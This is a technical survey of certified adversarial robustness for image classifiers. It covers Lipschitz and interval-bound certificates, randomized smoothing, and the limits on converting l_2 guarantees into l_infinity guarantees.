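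Ordinary adversarial training uses a different loss and balls that cross many region boundaries, so it meets these conditions only roughly. Measurements suggest that the match is close enough in l_2. On CIFAR-10, Roth and colleagues trained one seven-layer network adversarially and another with a penalty on the largest singular value of J at the training images, tuned to the same clean accuracy. The two were about equally robust at every attack strength, and both stayed close to linear out to the radius used in training. A third network, trained with a penalty on the layers' singular values instead, was barely more robust than an undefended one. The singular values of J were also nearly the same in these two networks, which is fair evidence that a global product is a poor measure of gradients near the data.

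The choice of p determines which gradients receive the smallest penalty. For a single margin, l_2 training penalises the Euclidean length of the gradient, and l_infinity training penalises the sum of its absolute entries. If two gradients have the same Euclidean length, the l_infinity penalty is smaller for the more concentrated one.

Requiring l_infinity robustness can reduce accuracy. Zhao gives an example with labels ±1, one feature that nearly always equals the label, and many noisy features whose means are η times the label. Averaging the noisy features gives high accuracy, but an l_infinity perturbation of about η can shift them all and erase their signal. A robust classifier therefore has to put its weight on the one strong feature.

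### Imposing sparsity directly

Steunou and colleagues concentrate the weights before training the classifier. They compute a projection W with 100 to 200 components, using ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) or sparse PCA. On MNIST, sparse PCA keeps about 5% of the weights in each component. If a linear classifier with weights u follows the projection, the whole model is linear with weights Wᵀu, and its exact radii are the margin divided by ‖Wᵀu‖_1 in l_infinity and ‖Wᵀu‖_2 in l_2.

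A component with unit l_2 norm on MNIST has an l_1 norm of up to √784 = 28 if it uses every pixel, but at most 6.3 if it uses only 39. Sparsity can thus make a component up to 4.5 times less sensitive to l_infinity perturbations without changing its l_2 sensitivity.

The experiments used a small nonlinear network after the projection, so the exact radii don't apply, and the results come from attacks. Under a one-step l_infinity attack of size 0.1 on MNIST, accuracy fell below 80% with ordinary PCA but stayed above 95% with the sparse version. At 0.2, the sparse model was still at about 70%, while the ordinary one was close to guessing. The sparse model also did better at telling aeroplanes from frogs in greyscale CIFAR-10 images.

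In l_2 the advantage was smaller and accuracy declined more slowly, partly because Steunou and colleagues tested the same range of radii, 0.01 to 0.20, in both norms. The l_2 ball of radius 0.2 lies inside the l_infinity ball of radius 0.2.

They attribute the gains to smaller operator norms of W, but under their own definitions smaller norms explain only part of the gains. Ordinary PCA has orthonormal rows, so its 2→2 norm is 1, and no matrix with rows of length 1 can have a smaller one. Sparsity therefore can't improve the l_2 bound. In l_infinity, the ∞→2 norm is at most 28 for ordinary PCA on MNIST. For any matrix with r rows of length 1, this norm is at least √r, the Frobenius norm, which is about 14 for 200 components. The sparse projection can therefore lower it by at most a factor of 2 with 200 components, or 2.8 with 100. The remaining improvement must come from the network behind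 the projection or from larger margins.

### Certificates built for l_infinity

For a network with one hidden layer, semidefinite relaxation can bound L_∞ directly. Let unit j have input weights w_j and output weight v_j. The gradient is the sum of v_j w_j over the units that are on, and its l_1 norm is the largest inner product with a vector s of signs. If we write u_j = 1 for a unit that is on and u_j = −1 for one that is off, then

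L_∞ ≤ ½ max Σ_j (1 + u_j) v_j (w_j·s), over all signs u and s.

The maximum is the ∞→1 norm of a matrix whose rows are the vectors v_j w_j and their sum, so the relaxation overestimates it by a factor of at most 1.782 in any dimension. For the four-input network, the relaxation gives exactly 7. But it includes combinations of units that never occur together, so for ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) it gives 2 instead of 1.

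Interval bound propagation takes less computation and extends to any depth. It computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit, layer by layer, when each input can change by up to ε. In the four-input example, the hidden units lie within 2 ± 4ε and 0.6 ± 3ε, so the margin is at least 1.4 − 7ε and the certified radius is 0.2, which is again exact. This radius is larger than the one from the ∞→∞ product because interval propagation bounds each unit separately and only near one image. In deeper networks, the intervals widen quickly unless training keeps them narrow.

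Another approach is to build the network so that its Lipschitz constant L_∞ is known in advance. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) calls a network standard if it alternates affine layers with functions applied to each unit separately. Such a network normally keeps every score's L_∞ at or below 1 by limiting each row of weights to an l_1 norm of at most 1. The certified radius is then half the margin, since an l_infinity perturbation of size r can lower one score by up to r and raise another by up to r.

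Standard networks provably certify only very small l_infinity radii on some simple data. In one example, each input is a vector of d zeros and ones, labelled by whether it contains a one. Any two different inputs are 1 apart in l_infinity, so a radius of 1/2 is possible. Standard networks can't certify more than 1/(2d), which is 0.04/255 for d = 3,072.

An averaging argument proves it for this example by comparing the all-zero input with the same input after one randomly chosen coordinate is switched on. Each first-layer unit changes by the size of its weight on that coordinate, which averages at most 1/d because the sizes of the unit's weights add up to at most 1. A unit in the next layer combines these changes using weights whose sizes also add up to at most 1, so its average change is at most 1/d too. The same bound holds for every later layer, including the scores. The margins of the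 two inputs add up to at most the combined change in the two scores, which averages at most 2/d. So for at least one coordinate, one of the two inputs has a margin of at most 1/d and a certified radius of at most 1/(2d).

The limit applies to certificates from row norms, not to what ReLU networks can compute. A ReLU network can compute the larger of two positive numbers a and b as ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b). The true L_∞ of this function is 1, but the product of its layers' ∞→∞ norms is 4. Zhang and colleagues also show that any standard network with limited row norms has a worst-case error of at least 1/2 − 1/(2d) when approximating the maximum of d numbers between 0 and 1. Always outputting 1/2 gives a worst-case error of 1/2, which is only 1/(2d) larger.

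A unit that computes ‖x − w‖_∞ + b avoids this problem. By the triangle inequality, its output can't change by more than the l_infinity length of the change in x. If b and every entry of w are set to the same large negative number, the unit returns exactly the largest entry of x. Two layers of these units can represent every Boolean function. Zhang and colleagues' SortNet generalises them by sorting a layer's values before weighting them, and sorting also doesn't increase l_infinity distances.

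The strongest certified results for ordinary ReLU networks in a June 2026 comparison come from AD-CERT, the method in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. It trains with interval bounds and then runs a slower, more exact verifier. The table shows the share of test images with a proven correct label:

| Dataset | l_infinity radius | AD-CERT | SortNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.5% | 98.1% |
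| MNIST | 0.3 | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 65.1% | 56.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 35.8% | 40.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 28.2% | 18.2% |

In 2022 SortNet led on CIFAR-10 at both radii, and Zhang and colleagues suggested that Lipschitz designs might suit l_infinity better than verifying ordinary networks. By 2026 Lipschitz designs have the advantage only at 8/255, where *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still calls them the "unquestioned state-of-the-art". Certification at that radius greatly reduces clean accuracy, to about 54% for both networks.

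These figures depend as much on the training as on the verifier. At 2/255, the adversarially trained network that AD-CERT learns from had 72.4% accuracy under attack, but the verifier could not prove anything about any of the first ten images, given 1,000 seconds for each. AD-CERT's own network had 68.4% accuracy under attack, only three points above the accuracy the verifier could prove.

To match these results by conversion, an l_2 method would have to certify much larger balls on CIFAR-10, with radii of 0.43 for 2/255 and 1.74 for 8/255. Both are possible in principle, and certificates from added noise are the main candidates.

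On MNIST at an l_infinity radius of 0.3, however, converting an l_2 certificate can't work. It needs an l_2 radius of 0.3 × 28 = 8.4, and two digits of different classes can both be certified at that radius only if they are at least 16.8 apart. The average squared length of an MNIST image is about 88, and pixel values are never negative, so two images of that length are at most √176, or 13.3, apart. The l_2 balls of typical digits from different classes therefore overlap, while the l_infinity certificates cover 94% of the test set.

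## Randomized smoothing from l_2 to l_infinity

Randomized smoothing requires no access to a network's weights, and it works on networks far too large for the verifiers that prove l_infinity guarantees directly. However, it most naturally certifies robustness in l_2, so getting an l_infinity guarantee requires converting the l_2 certificate or using a different kind of noise.

### Gaussian noise and the l_2 radius

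Smoothing starts from an existing network, the base classifier. To classify an image x, the smoothed classifier

1. adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every colour value,
2. runs the base classifier on the noisy image,
3. repeats both steps many times, and
4. returns the most frequent label.

Let A be that label, and let p_A be the probability that the base classifier returns A on a noisy copy of x. An adversary who adds δ to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies by δ, but the region of inputs that the base classifier labels A stays where it is. A certificate has to bound how much of the shifted cloud still falls inside that region. From the votes, we know only that the region held a share p_A of the original cloud.

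So take the worst region with that share. At a point z, the density of the shifted cloud divided by that of the original is

exp((δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖_2²/2)/σ²),

which rises as z moves in the direction of δ. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on hypothesis tests, the region that loses most consists of the points where this ratio is smallest. That is a half-space, with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

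Along δ the cloud is a one-dimensional Gaussian. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse function. The boundary then lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) ahead of x. After the shift it is closer by ‖δ‖_2, so the region still holds at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖_2/σ)

of the cloud. This is more than half, and A still wins the vote, as long as

‖δ‖_2 < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

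Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this radius in 2019. Others had already derived certificates from differential privacy and Rényi divergence. *Position* (2025), a paper on what certified robustness does and doesn't offer for security, reports that the worst-case argument has performed best. The radius depends only on σ and p_A, which *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes as the black-box property of smoothing.

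Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so in practice certification uses a lower confidence bound estimated from samples. *RRISE* (2026) reports that this takes up to 100,000 samples per ImageNet image, or over 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 images. The number of samples also limits the radius. If all 100,000 samples are assigned the same class and the certificate is allowed to fail with probability 0.001, the lower bound on p_A is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ, the largest any image can get with that many samples.

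Some recent work reduces this computation. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote shares and calibrates it once. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) approximates the distribution of the noisy outputs from a single run of the network and samples from that approximation, which reduces the computation per image by nearly a factor of ten. Its confidence bound covers only sampling error within the approximation, so the error of the approximation itself needs a separate argument. Both methods use an estimate of p_A in the same l_2 formula, so neither changes how the l_2 guarantee transfers to l_infinity.

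### Converting the radius

Dividing by √d gives the l_infinity guarantee. With σ = 0.5:

| p_A | l_2 radius | l_infinity, CIFAR-10 | l_infinity, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.34 | 1.6/255 | 0.2/255 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 2.9/255 | 0.4/255 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 | 5.4/255 | 0.8/255 |
| 0.999 | 1.55 | 7.1/255 | 1.0/255 |
| 0.99993 (all 100,000 votes agree) | 1.91 | 8.8/255 | 1.3/255 |

The radii in the CIFAR-10 column are large enough to be useful. Smoothing can just certify the usual radius of 8/255, but only with a p_A of 0.99975. On ImageNet, even a p_A of 0.99 gives a radius smaller than 1/255, the smallest change possible in an 8-bit image. Certifying 8/255 there requires an l_2 radius of 12.2. Since the radius can't exceed 3.8σ, the noise would need a standard deviation of at least 3.2, more than three times the full range of pixel values.

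For Gaussian smoothing, dividing the certified l_2 radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) by √d gives the largest l_infinity radius that can be certified from p_A alone. The worst-case base classifier for a given p_A is a half-space, which can face in any direction, including that of a vector whose entries all have the same magnitude. In that case, changing every colour value by σΦ⁻¹(p_A)/√d reaches the smoothed classifier's decision boundary. A certificate based only on p_A can't rule out this base classifier, so it can't guarantee a larger radius. Certifying a larger one requires different noise or more information about the base classifier.

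### Three limits on other noise

Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction, while an l_infinity adversary does the most damage along the diagonals of a cube. In 2020, three groups studied whether noise of another shape could avoid the factor of √d, and all three found that it largely could not.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, assume that every entry of the noise is an independent draw from the same symmetric, continuous distribution with variance σ². For p above 2, and with 1 − p_A as the runner-up's probability, the largest l_p radius that such noise can certify is at most

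σ / (√(2(1 − p_A)) d^(1/2 − 1/p)).

The proof needs only one bad base classifier. This classifier sums all the colour values and returns A unless the noise has raised the total by more than s, where s is chosen so that A has probability p_A. The summed noise has standard deviation σ√d, so s is at most σ√d/√(2(1 − p_A)) by Chebyshev's inequality. An adversary who raises every value by ε raises the total by εd, and the smoothed classifier's label flips once εd exceeds s, so an ε of order σ/√d is enough. The summed noise behaves much like a Gaussian whatever the distribution of the individual draws.

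For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the limit on the l_infinity radius is 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2.3/255 on ImageNet, three times the Gaussian radius in each case. Kumar and colleagues also prove a tighter limit for a family that includes Laplace and Gaussian noise, which stays below four times the Gaussian radius as p_A approaches 1. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the shape of the noise hardly affected the base classifier's accuracy at a given σ, so changing the shape doesn't seem to make the images easier to classify.

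Noise drawn uniformly from an l_1 ball of radius b has dependent entries, and it provably can't certify a radius of more than 2b/d in any norm. Each entry has a standard deviation σ of about √2·b/d, so the limit is about √2·σ, which doesn't shrink with dimension when σ is fixed. This result therefore left open the possibility that dependent noise could avoid a limit that shrinks with dimension.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allow any noise distribution, with entries as dependent as one likes. They suppose that the noise works for every base classifier: whenever the top class leads the runner-up by more than γ in probability, the label survives every l_p perturbation of size ε. For p above 2, at least 99% of the entries must then have a variance of order

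ε² d^(1 − 2/p) (1 − γ)/γ².

In l_infinity the variance grows in proportion to d. The argument has three steps.

- Shifting the noise by any allowed perturbation must leave its distribution nearly unchanged. If some test could tell shifted from unshifted noise with an advantage above γ, that test could serve as the base classifier and break the guarantee.
- Noise that barely changes under a shift must be spread out in that direction. An interval as long as the shift can hold at most γ of the probability, so most of the noise needs on the order of 1/γ such intervals.
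- The l_infinity ball of radius ε contains at least d/2 mutually perpendicular vectors with l_2 lengths of order ε√d. (Where a Hadamard matrix exists, its rows times ε supply d of them.) The noise must spread over a distance of that order along each, and by Pythagoras its squared length is then of order ε²d², or ε²d per entry.

The proof extends the result from a few noisy entries to 99% of all entries by removing the entry with the largest variance and repeating the argument on the rest.

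The theorem's constants are loose. For ε = 8/255 and γ = 0.5, it requires an average variance equivalent to a standard deviation of 0.087 on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on ImageNet. Gaussian smoothing would use 2.6 and 18, about thirty times more. Blum and colleagues conclude that Gaussian smoothing followed by division by √d is almost optimal for l_infinity. This is right for the growth with d, but the theorem does not rule out a method that uses much less noise.

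A large variance doesn't by itself make a smoothed classifier useless, because a base classifier might be able to ignore the noise. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, make this objection and prove a theorem about usefulness instead. Their noise may even have a different distribution at every input. They ask two things of it:

- **Robustness.** If a label has probability at least 1/2 + s at x, it has probability at least 1/2 at every input within ε of x.
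- **Accuracy.** For any two inputs at least 1 apart, some base classifier gives a label probabilities that differ by at least h.

If s is small enough compared with h, ε is at most a constant times min(1, d^(1/p − 1/2)). This bound is constant for p up to 2 and of order 1/√d for l_infinity. Gaussian noise achieves the same dependence on d for every p.

The proof treats smoothing as a map that sends each input to a probability distribution. The map must keep nearby inputs close together for robustness and distant ones apart for accuracy, so it must roughly preserve distances. Yang and colleagues use cotype, a property of Banach spaces, to show that no such map can preserve l_infinity distances well.

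A space has cotype 2 with constant C if the average length of a sum of vectors with random signs is always at least 1/C times the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. For the d unit coordinate vectors, that square root is √d. Their signed sums also have length √d in l_2, but only length 1 in l_infinity, so C must be at least √d for l_infinity. For the space of distributions, C doesn't depend on dimension. Signed sums there can't be as short as those in l_infinity, so any map from l_infinity into that space distorts distances by a factor of at least order √d. In l_p the signed sums have length d^(1/p), so the factor becomes d^(1/2 − 1/p).

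### What the limits assume

| | Noise allowed | What the theorem limits | Numbers for a real image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | independent and identical in every entry | radius at a given p_A | about three times the Gaussian radius |
| Blum and colleagues | any distribution, the same at every input | variance needed for a given radius | about a thirtieth of the Gaussian σ |
| Yang and colleagues | any, and it may vary with the input | radius at which smoothing stays useful | constants not specified |

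Yang and colleagues prove the broadest theorem, and Kumar and colleagues give the most usable figures. All three results limit the robustness that anyone can prove from label probabilities. The only classifiers they show to be vulnerable were constructed for the purpose, so a smoothed ImageNet network could be robust far beyond its certificate.

Yang and colleagues call their accuracy condition very mild, but it is strict in l_infinity. Two images that differ in a single colour value, 0 in one and 1 in the other, are already 1 apart, so the noise has to leave that one difference detectable. Photographs of different classes normally differ in many values. If σ grows in proportion to √d, Gaussian noise certifies the same l_infinity radius in every dimension, and two images that differ by a fixed amount in every value remain equally distinguishable. The noise hides only differences confined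 to a few values. For the same reason, the growing variance in the theorem of Blum and colleagues is less alarming, at least for images whose content survives averaging over neighbouring pixels.

Yang and colleagues' theorem is also limited to problems with two classes, and they don't know whether an equally strong barrier applies in general. The theorem does hold for current certificates, however, because they compare only the top two classes.

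### Noise shaped for l_1

Changing the noise does help against l_1 perturbations. Draw each entry uniformly between −λ and λ, so that the noisy copies fill a cube of side 2λ centred on the image. Shifting the cube by v leaves an overlap of

(1 − |v_1|/2λ) × … × (1 − |v_d|/2λ) ≥ 1 − ‖v‖_1/2λ

of its volume. The probability of A can therefore fall by at most ‖v‖_1/2λ, and the label survives while

‖v‖_1 < 2λ(p_A − 1/2).

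Uniform noise on the cube [-λ, λ]^d certifies an l_1 radius that doesn't depend on the dimension d, because an l_1 adversary does best by shifting the cube along one axis, which uncovers only a thin slab. The same noise works very poorly against an l_infinity adversary, who can shift the cube along a diagonal and uncover a slab along every axis. Kumar and colleagues show that it can't certify an l_infinity radius of 2λ/d or more, even if the top class has probability p_A = 1 under the noise. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, that limit is under 0.15/255.

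Yang and colleagues work out the best shape in general. Among shapes of equal volume, it is the one that uncovers volume most slowly as the worst allowed shift begins. This shape is a Wulff crystal, known in physics for minimising a crystal's surface energy. For l_1 it is a cube and for l_2 a ball. For l_infinity it is a complicated polytope, a rhombus in two dimensions and a rhombic dodecahedron in three, that a ball approximates to within a constant factor. This is a geometric reason why Gaussian noise is hard to beat in l_infinity. In their l_infinity experiments on CIFAR-10, noise with spherical contours beat noise with cubic or l_1-ball contours.

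Their optimality theorem concerns images on which A barely wins. At a p_A of 0.75 and σ = 0.5, uniform noise certifies an l_1 radius of 0.43 against 0.34 for Gaussian noise. At 0.99 the order reverses, to 0.85 against 1.16. Close votes probably matter more for large radii, which require heavy noise. In 2020, at any rate, uniform noise set the record for certified l_1 accuracy, well ahead of the Laplace noise that held it before:

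| l_1 radius | ImageNet, Laplace | ImageNet, uniform | CIFAR-10, Laplace | CIFAR-10, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48% | 55% | 61% | 70% |
| 1 | 40% | 49% | 39% | 59% |
| 2 | 26% | 42% | 16% | 43% |
| 4 | 14% | 25% | 3% | 18% |

Training the base classifier to predict consistently under noise raised the figures at radius 4 to 39% on ImageNet and 28% on CIFAR-10, but 4 is only a third of the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 12. The certified radii are of the same order on both datasets, as the cotype theorem would suggest, because a larger image neither helps nor hurts in l_1.

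### A limit within l_2

Wu and colleagues extended the question to l_2 itself in 2021. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, restate the result for continuous noise that is symmetric about the origin. Let Ψ(t) be the probability that the noise has l_2 length below t. The certified l_2 radius is then less than

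(5/√d) Ψ⁻¹(p_A/(1 − 5×10⁻⁷)).

Xia and colleagues read this as a radius that shrinks like 1/√d, which is true only if the total length of the noise stays fixed as the image grows, as in their graph, which sets σ = 1/√d. With σ fixed, Gaussian noise has a length of about σ√d, the two square roots cancel, and the bound is roughly 5σ in every dimension. At σ = 0.5 the bound is about 2.6 on CIFAR-10, compared with the radius of 1.16 at p_A = 0.99. So the theorem caps l_2 certificates at a few times σ, the standard deviation of the noise on each colour value, much as the number of samples already does, and it doesn't add a second factor of √d to the l_infinity conversion.

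### Measuring more than p_A

The half-space that limits Gaussian certificates has its boundary close to the image, but a trained network's decision region may look nothing like a half-space. Suppose a base classifier for CIFAR-10 returns A only within l_2 distance 28.5 of x, and everywhere within that distance. With σ = 0.5, the length of the noise is nearly always close to σ√d = 27.7, and it is below 28.5 with probability 0.99. The ordinary certificate is therefore 1.16 again.

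The true l_2 radius is about six times the certified one. Most noise vectors are almost perpendicular to any given shift, so a shift of length r raises the typical distance of the noisy samples from x only to √(σ²d + r²). The smoothed classifier's prediction doesn't change until r reaches 6.8. Converted to l_infinity, that is 31/255 instead of 5.4/255, and the same construction on ImageNet gives 12/255 instead of 0.8/255. The two base classifiers have the same p_A, so distinguishing them requires measuring something else.

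Double sampling also records the votes under a second, truncated noise distribution, which can rule out a half-space close to x. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal, 2023) reports that the method's inventors proved an l_2 radius of order √d. This converts to an l_infinity radius that doesn't shrink as d grows, which in theory removes the whole loss, though not for every base classifier. If the base classifier is a half-space, Gaussian smoothing leaves its boundary in place, 2.33σ from an image with p_A = 0.99, in any dimension. The gain depends on the network's errors being far from the image, and the second round of sampling adds computation.

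Other methods collect different information. Yang and colleagues discuss one that computes many moments of the base classifier's outputs and is about 100 times slower than certification from p_A. Several use the gradient of the smoothed classifier, which also rules out the half-space if it is smaller than the gradient the half-space would produce. Kumari and colleagues note that later work has bounded how much these gradient methods can gain.

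### Fewer dimensions

If the dimension d is the problem, one can reduce it before adding the noise. A matrix W projects the image to a lower-dimensional vector, and smoothing is applied to a classifier that takes this vector as input. By the definition of the operator norm, a certified l_2 radius of R for the projected vector gives a certified l_infinity radius of R/‖W‖_{∞→2} for the image.

The simplest case is averaging, which replaces each 7 by 7 block of an ImageNet photograph with its mean and leaves a 32 by 32 image. An l_infinity perturbation of size ε changes each mean by at most ε, so the 3,072 means change by at most 55.4ε in l_2. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99 on the small image, the l_infinity guarantee for the full photograph is 5.4/255, the same as for CIFAR-10, compared with 0.8/255 without averaging. However, the base classifier must now recognise the object in a noisy thumbnail.

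This is consistent with the impossibility theorems. Averaging 49 independent values divides the standard deviation of their noise by 7, so the procedure is equivalent to adding noise with σ = 3.5 to the full photograph and smoothing a base classifier that averages first. Noise this large hides any difference confined to a few pixels.

Kumari and colleagues describe a related method, projected randomized smoothing, which assumes that natural images lie near a surface of much lower dimension. According to Xia and colleagues, it improves a lower bound on the volume of the certified region. This need not improve the l_infinity radius, which grows only if W also shortens the flat vectors.

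Xia and colleagues keep all the pixels and split the image into two interleaved halves. Each half gets its own base classifier and its own noise, and the smoothed classifier adds the two sets of probabilities. If the top class has probabilities p and p′ on the two halves, the certified l_2 radius is

(σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(p) + Φ⁻¹(p′)).

To change the prediction, an adversary needs perturbations to the two halves whose l_2 norms add up to at least σ(Φ⁻¹(p) + Φ⁻¹(p′)). The combined l_2 norm is smallest when the two norms are equal, which gives the factor of √2. With both probabilities at 0.99 and σ = 0.5, the radius rises from 1.16 to 1.65, or 7.6/255 in l_infinity on CIFAR-10. Xia and colleagues describe the new rate as 1/√m + 1/√n for parts of m and n entries. For equal halves that is 2.8/√d, so the method improves the constant but not the dependence on dimension. It also needs two classifiers that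 each do as well on half the pixels as one did on all of them.

### Feasible inputs and controllable features

Many of the noisy inputs sampled in randomized smoothing could never occur. Discarding those, or the ones on which the base classifier is unsure, gives the top class a larger share of the remaining votes. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) show in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that using that share in the usual formula for the certified radius can give a radius that is too large.

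Their simplest example has a one-dimensional input, σ = 1 and a base classifier that returns 0 for negative numbers and 1 for positive ones. The filter discards noisy inputs between −1 and 1. At x = −0.1, label 0 gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the label changes at 0, only 0.1 away. The formula bounds how much the probability of a fixed region can change as x moves, but a label's share of the remaining votes also depends on how many noisy inputs pass the filter, which changes with x too.

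The certificate becomes valid if discarded inputs are counted in the total. In the example, 18.4% of all noisy inputs pass the filter with label 0 and 13.6% pass with label 1. Half the difference between Φ⁻¹(0.184) and Φ⁻¹(0.136) is 0.1, exactly the distance to the boundary. Khilji and colleagues prove that this version is always valid, and that for arbitrary filters, no positive radius can be guaranteed from shares of the surviving votes alone. They also find real label changes inside the invalid radii computed from those shares for AuditVotes, a released confidence filter.

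If the retained set is convex, the usual formula remains valid for the votes that are kept. The set of images with all values between 0 and 1 is convex, so the formula still applies when noisy samples are restricted to that set. The result is still an l_2 radius, and converting it to an l_infinity guarantee still divides the radius by √d. Feasibility constraints reduce that factor only when they limit which entries the adversary can change.

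Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, has such a case. The classifiers are two language models with 8 billion parameters each, which read a description of a network connection and decide whether it is an attack. An attacker controls some features of the connection, such as packet sizes and the destination port, but not how the server responds. Li adds noise only to the controllable features. There are 14 to 27 of them, so √d is between 3.7 and 5.2. With σ = 0.25, plain conversion certifies these shares of connections at an l_infinity radius of 0.05:

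| Dataset | Controllable features | l_2 radius needed | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 | 0.187 | 69% | 55% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 25 | 0.250 | 65% | 100% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 27 | 0.260 | 3% | 4% |

The failure on RT-IoT2022 occurred because the models hadn't learned to make consistent predictions under noise, and it has little to do with norms. When Li doubled the number of noisy copies in training, both reached about 65%.

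Dimension still matters at this scale. If an attacker could change all 82 features in HIKARI-2021, the conversion would require an l_2 radius of 0.453. Li uses 200 noisy samples per connection, which caps the radius at 0.456, so all 200 votes would have to agree.

The evidence for choosing the controllable features in particular is weaker. Li also trained models with noise on all features, then certified them with noise on randomly chosen sets of the same size. At an l_2 radius of 0.05, the random sets averaged 72% and the controllable features 70%, although only the second figure is for a guarantee against this attacker. Each test set has only 120 to 168 connections. Some controllable features are also binary flags, and flipping one changes it by 1, which is twenty times the l_infinity radius that the certificates cover.

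## Vulnerability theorems proved in l_2 and their l_infinity versions

Some theorems prove that adversarial examples must exist, either for every classifier on certain data or for nearly every network with random weights. Most of them measure the perturbation in l_2. A vector's l_infinity norm is never larger than its l_2 norm, so an adversarial perturbation of l_2 length ε has l_infinity length at most ε.

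That length is usually too large to be informative. An l_2 perturbation of length 1, spread evenly over an ImageNet image, changes each colour value by only about 0.7/255. A useful l_infinity version needs a perturbation whose entries are all small, and not every l_2 theorem gives one.

### The isoperimetric argument on the sphere

An isoperimetric inequality gives a lower bound on how much a set grows when we add every point within distance ε of it. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) used such inequalities in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* to prove vulnerability results that apply to every classifier.

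Their simplest case has inputs on the unit sphere in d dimensions. Suppose a classifier gives the label c to at most half of the sphere, so that the other labels cover at least half. An input with label c is safe only if it lies further than ε from the region with the other labels. Among all sets that cover at least half of the sphere, a half-sphere grows least, and the points further than ε from a half-sphere make up at most √(π/8) exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2) of the surface. If the images of class c are nowhere more than V times as dense as uniformly distributed points, a random one is misclassified or within ε of another label with probability at least

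1 − V √(π/8) exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2).

For d = 3,072, V = 1 and ε = 0.05, this is 98.7%.

The distance here runs along the surface of the sphere. It is at least as large as the l_2 distance, which is at least as large as the l_infinity distance, so the theorem holds in l_infinity with the same ε. Shafahi and colleagues remark that their l_infinity guarantee is much stronger on the sphere than on a cube of images, but most of the difference comes from scale. A typical entry of a point on the unit sphere has size 1/√d, or 0.018 here, so an l_infinity perturbation of 0.05 is nearly three times the size of a typical entry. On a sphere of radius √d, where typical entries have size 1, the exponent is close to −ε²/2, which does not depend on d.

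### The cube

Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 fill a cube. The cube has no known extremal shape as simple as the half-sphere, so Shafahi and colleagues map Gaussian vectors into the cube.

1. Take a vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers and apply Φ, the Gaussian distribution function, to each. The result is uniformly distributed in the cube.
2. The slope of Φ is never more than 1/√(2π), so this map shortens every l_2 distance by a factor of at least √(2π), or about 2.5.
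3. Among sets with the same Gaussian probability, half-spaces grow least. A set with probability 1/2 grows to at least Φ(t) when we add every point within l_2 distance t.
4. A set that fills half of the cube therefore grows to at least Φ(√(2π) ε) when we add every point within l_2 distance ε.

The proof uses the standard conversion factors for other norms. For l_1, it divides ε by √d. The factor from l_2 to l_infinity is 1, so the l_infinity theorem is the l_2 theorem converted by the direction rule. The proof does not use the additional perturbations available to an l_infinity adversary.

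If the classifier gives label c to at most half of the cube and the density of class c never exceeds U, a random image of the class is misclassified or vulnerable with probability at least

1 − U exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The theorem is printed with 2π in the exponent, but *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrects this to π, which is what the proof gives. With U = 1 and an l_2 radius of 1, the formula gives a probability of 99.3% in any dimension. With an l_infinity radius of 8/255, it gives a negative number. Step 4 is a little sharper, but it shows only that a set filling half of the cube grows to 53.1% of it.

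### A classifier that reads one pixel

Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the weakness of their l_infinity bound mostly does not come from their method, because some sets grow almost as slowly as the bound allows. For example, suppose a classifier labels inputs only by whether the first colour value, x_1, is above 1/2. An l_infinity adversary can flip the label only if x_1 is within ε of 1/2, which is true of a share 2ε of uniformly distributed inputs, or 6.3% at ε = 8/255.

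For any classifier that divides the cube into two parts of equal volume, step 4 gives a vulnerable share of at least 2Φ(√(2π) ε) − 1. At ε = 8/255 this is also 6.3%. The two figures agree to within a hundredth of a percentage point, so no lower bound that holds for all classifiers on uniform inputs can be noticeably higher.

Compare a second classifier, which adds up all the values and checks whether the total is above d/2. For d = 3,072 the shares of uniform inputs whose label an adversary can flip are:

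| Perturbation | Lower bound for any equal split | Reads one value | Adds up all values |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_2, radius 0.1 | 20% | 20% | 27% |
| l_2, radius 0.5 | 79% | 100% | 92% |
| l_infinity, radius 8/255 | 6.3% | 6.3% | nearly 100% |

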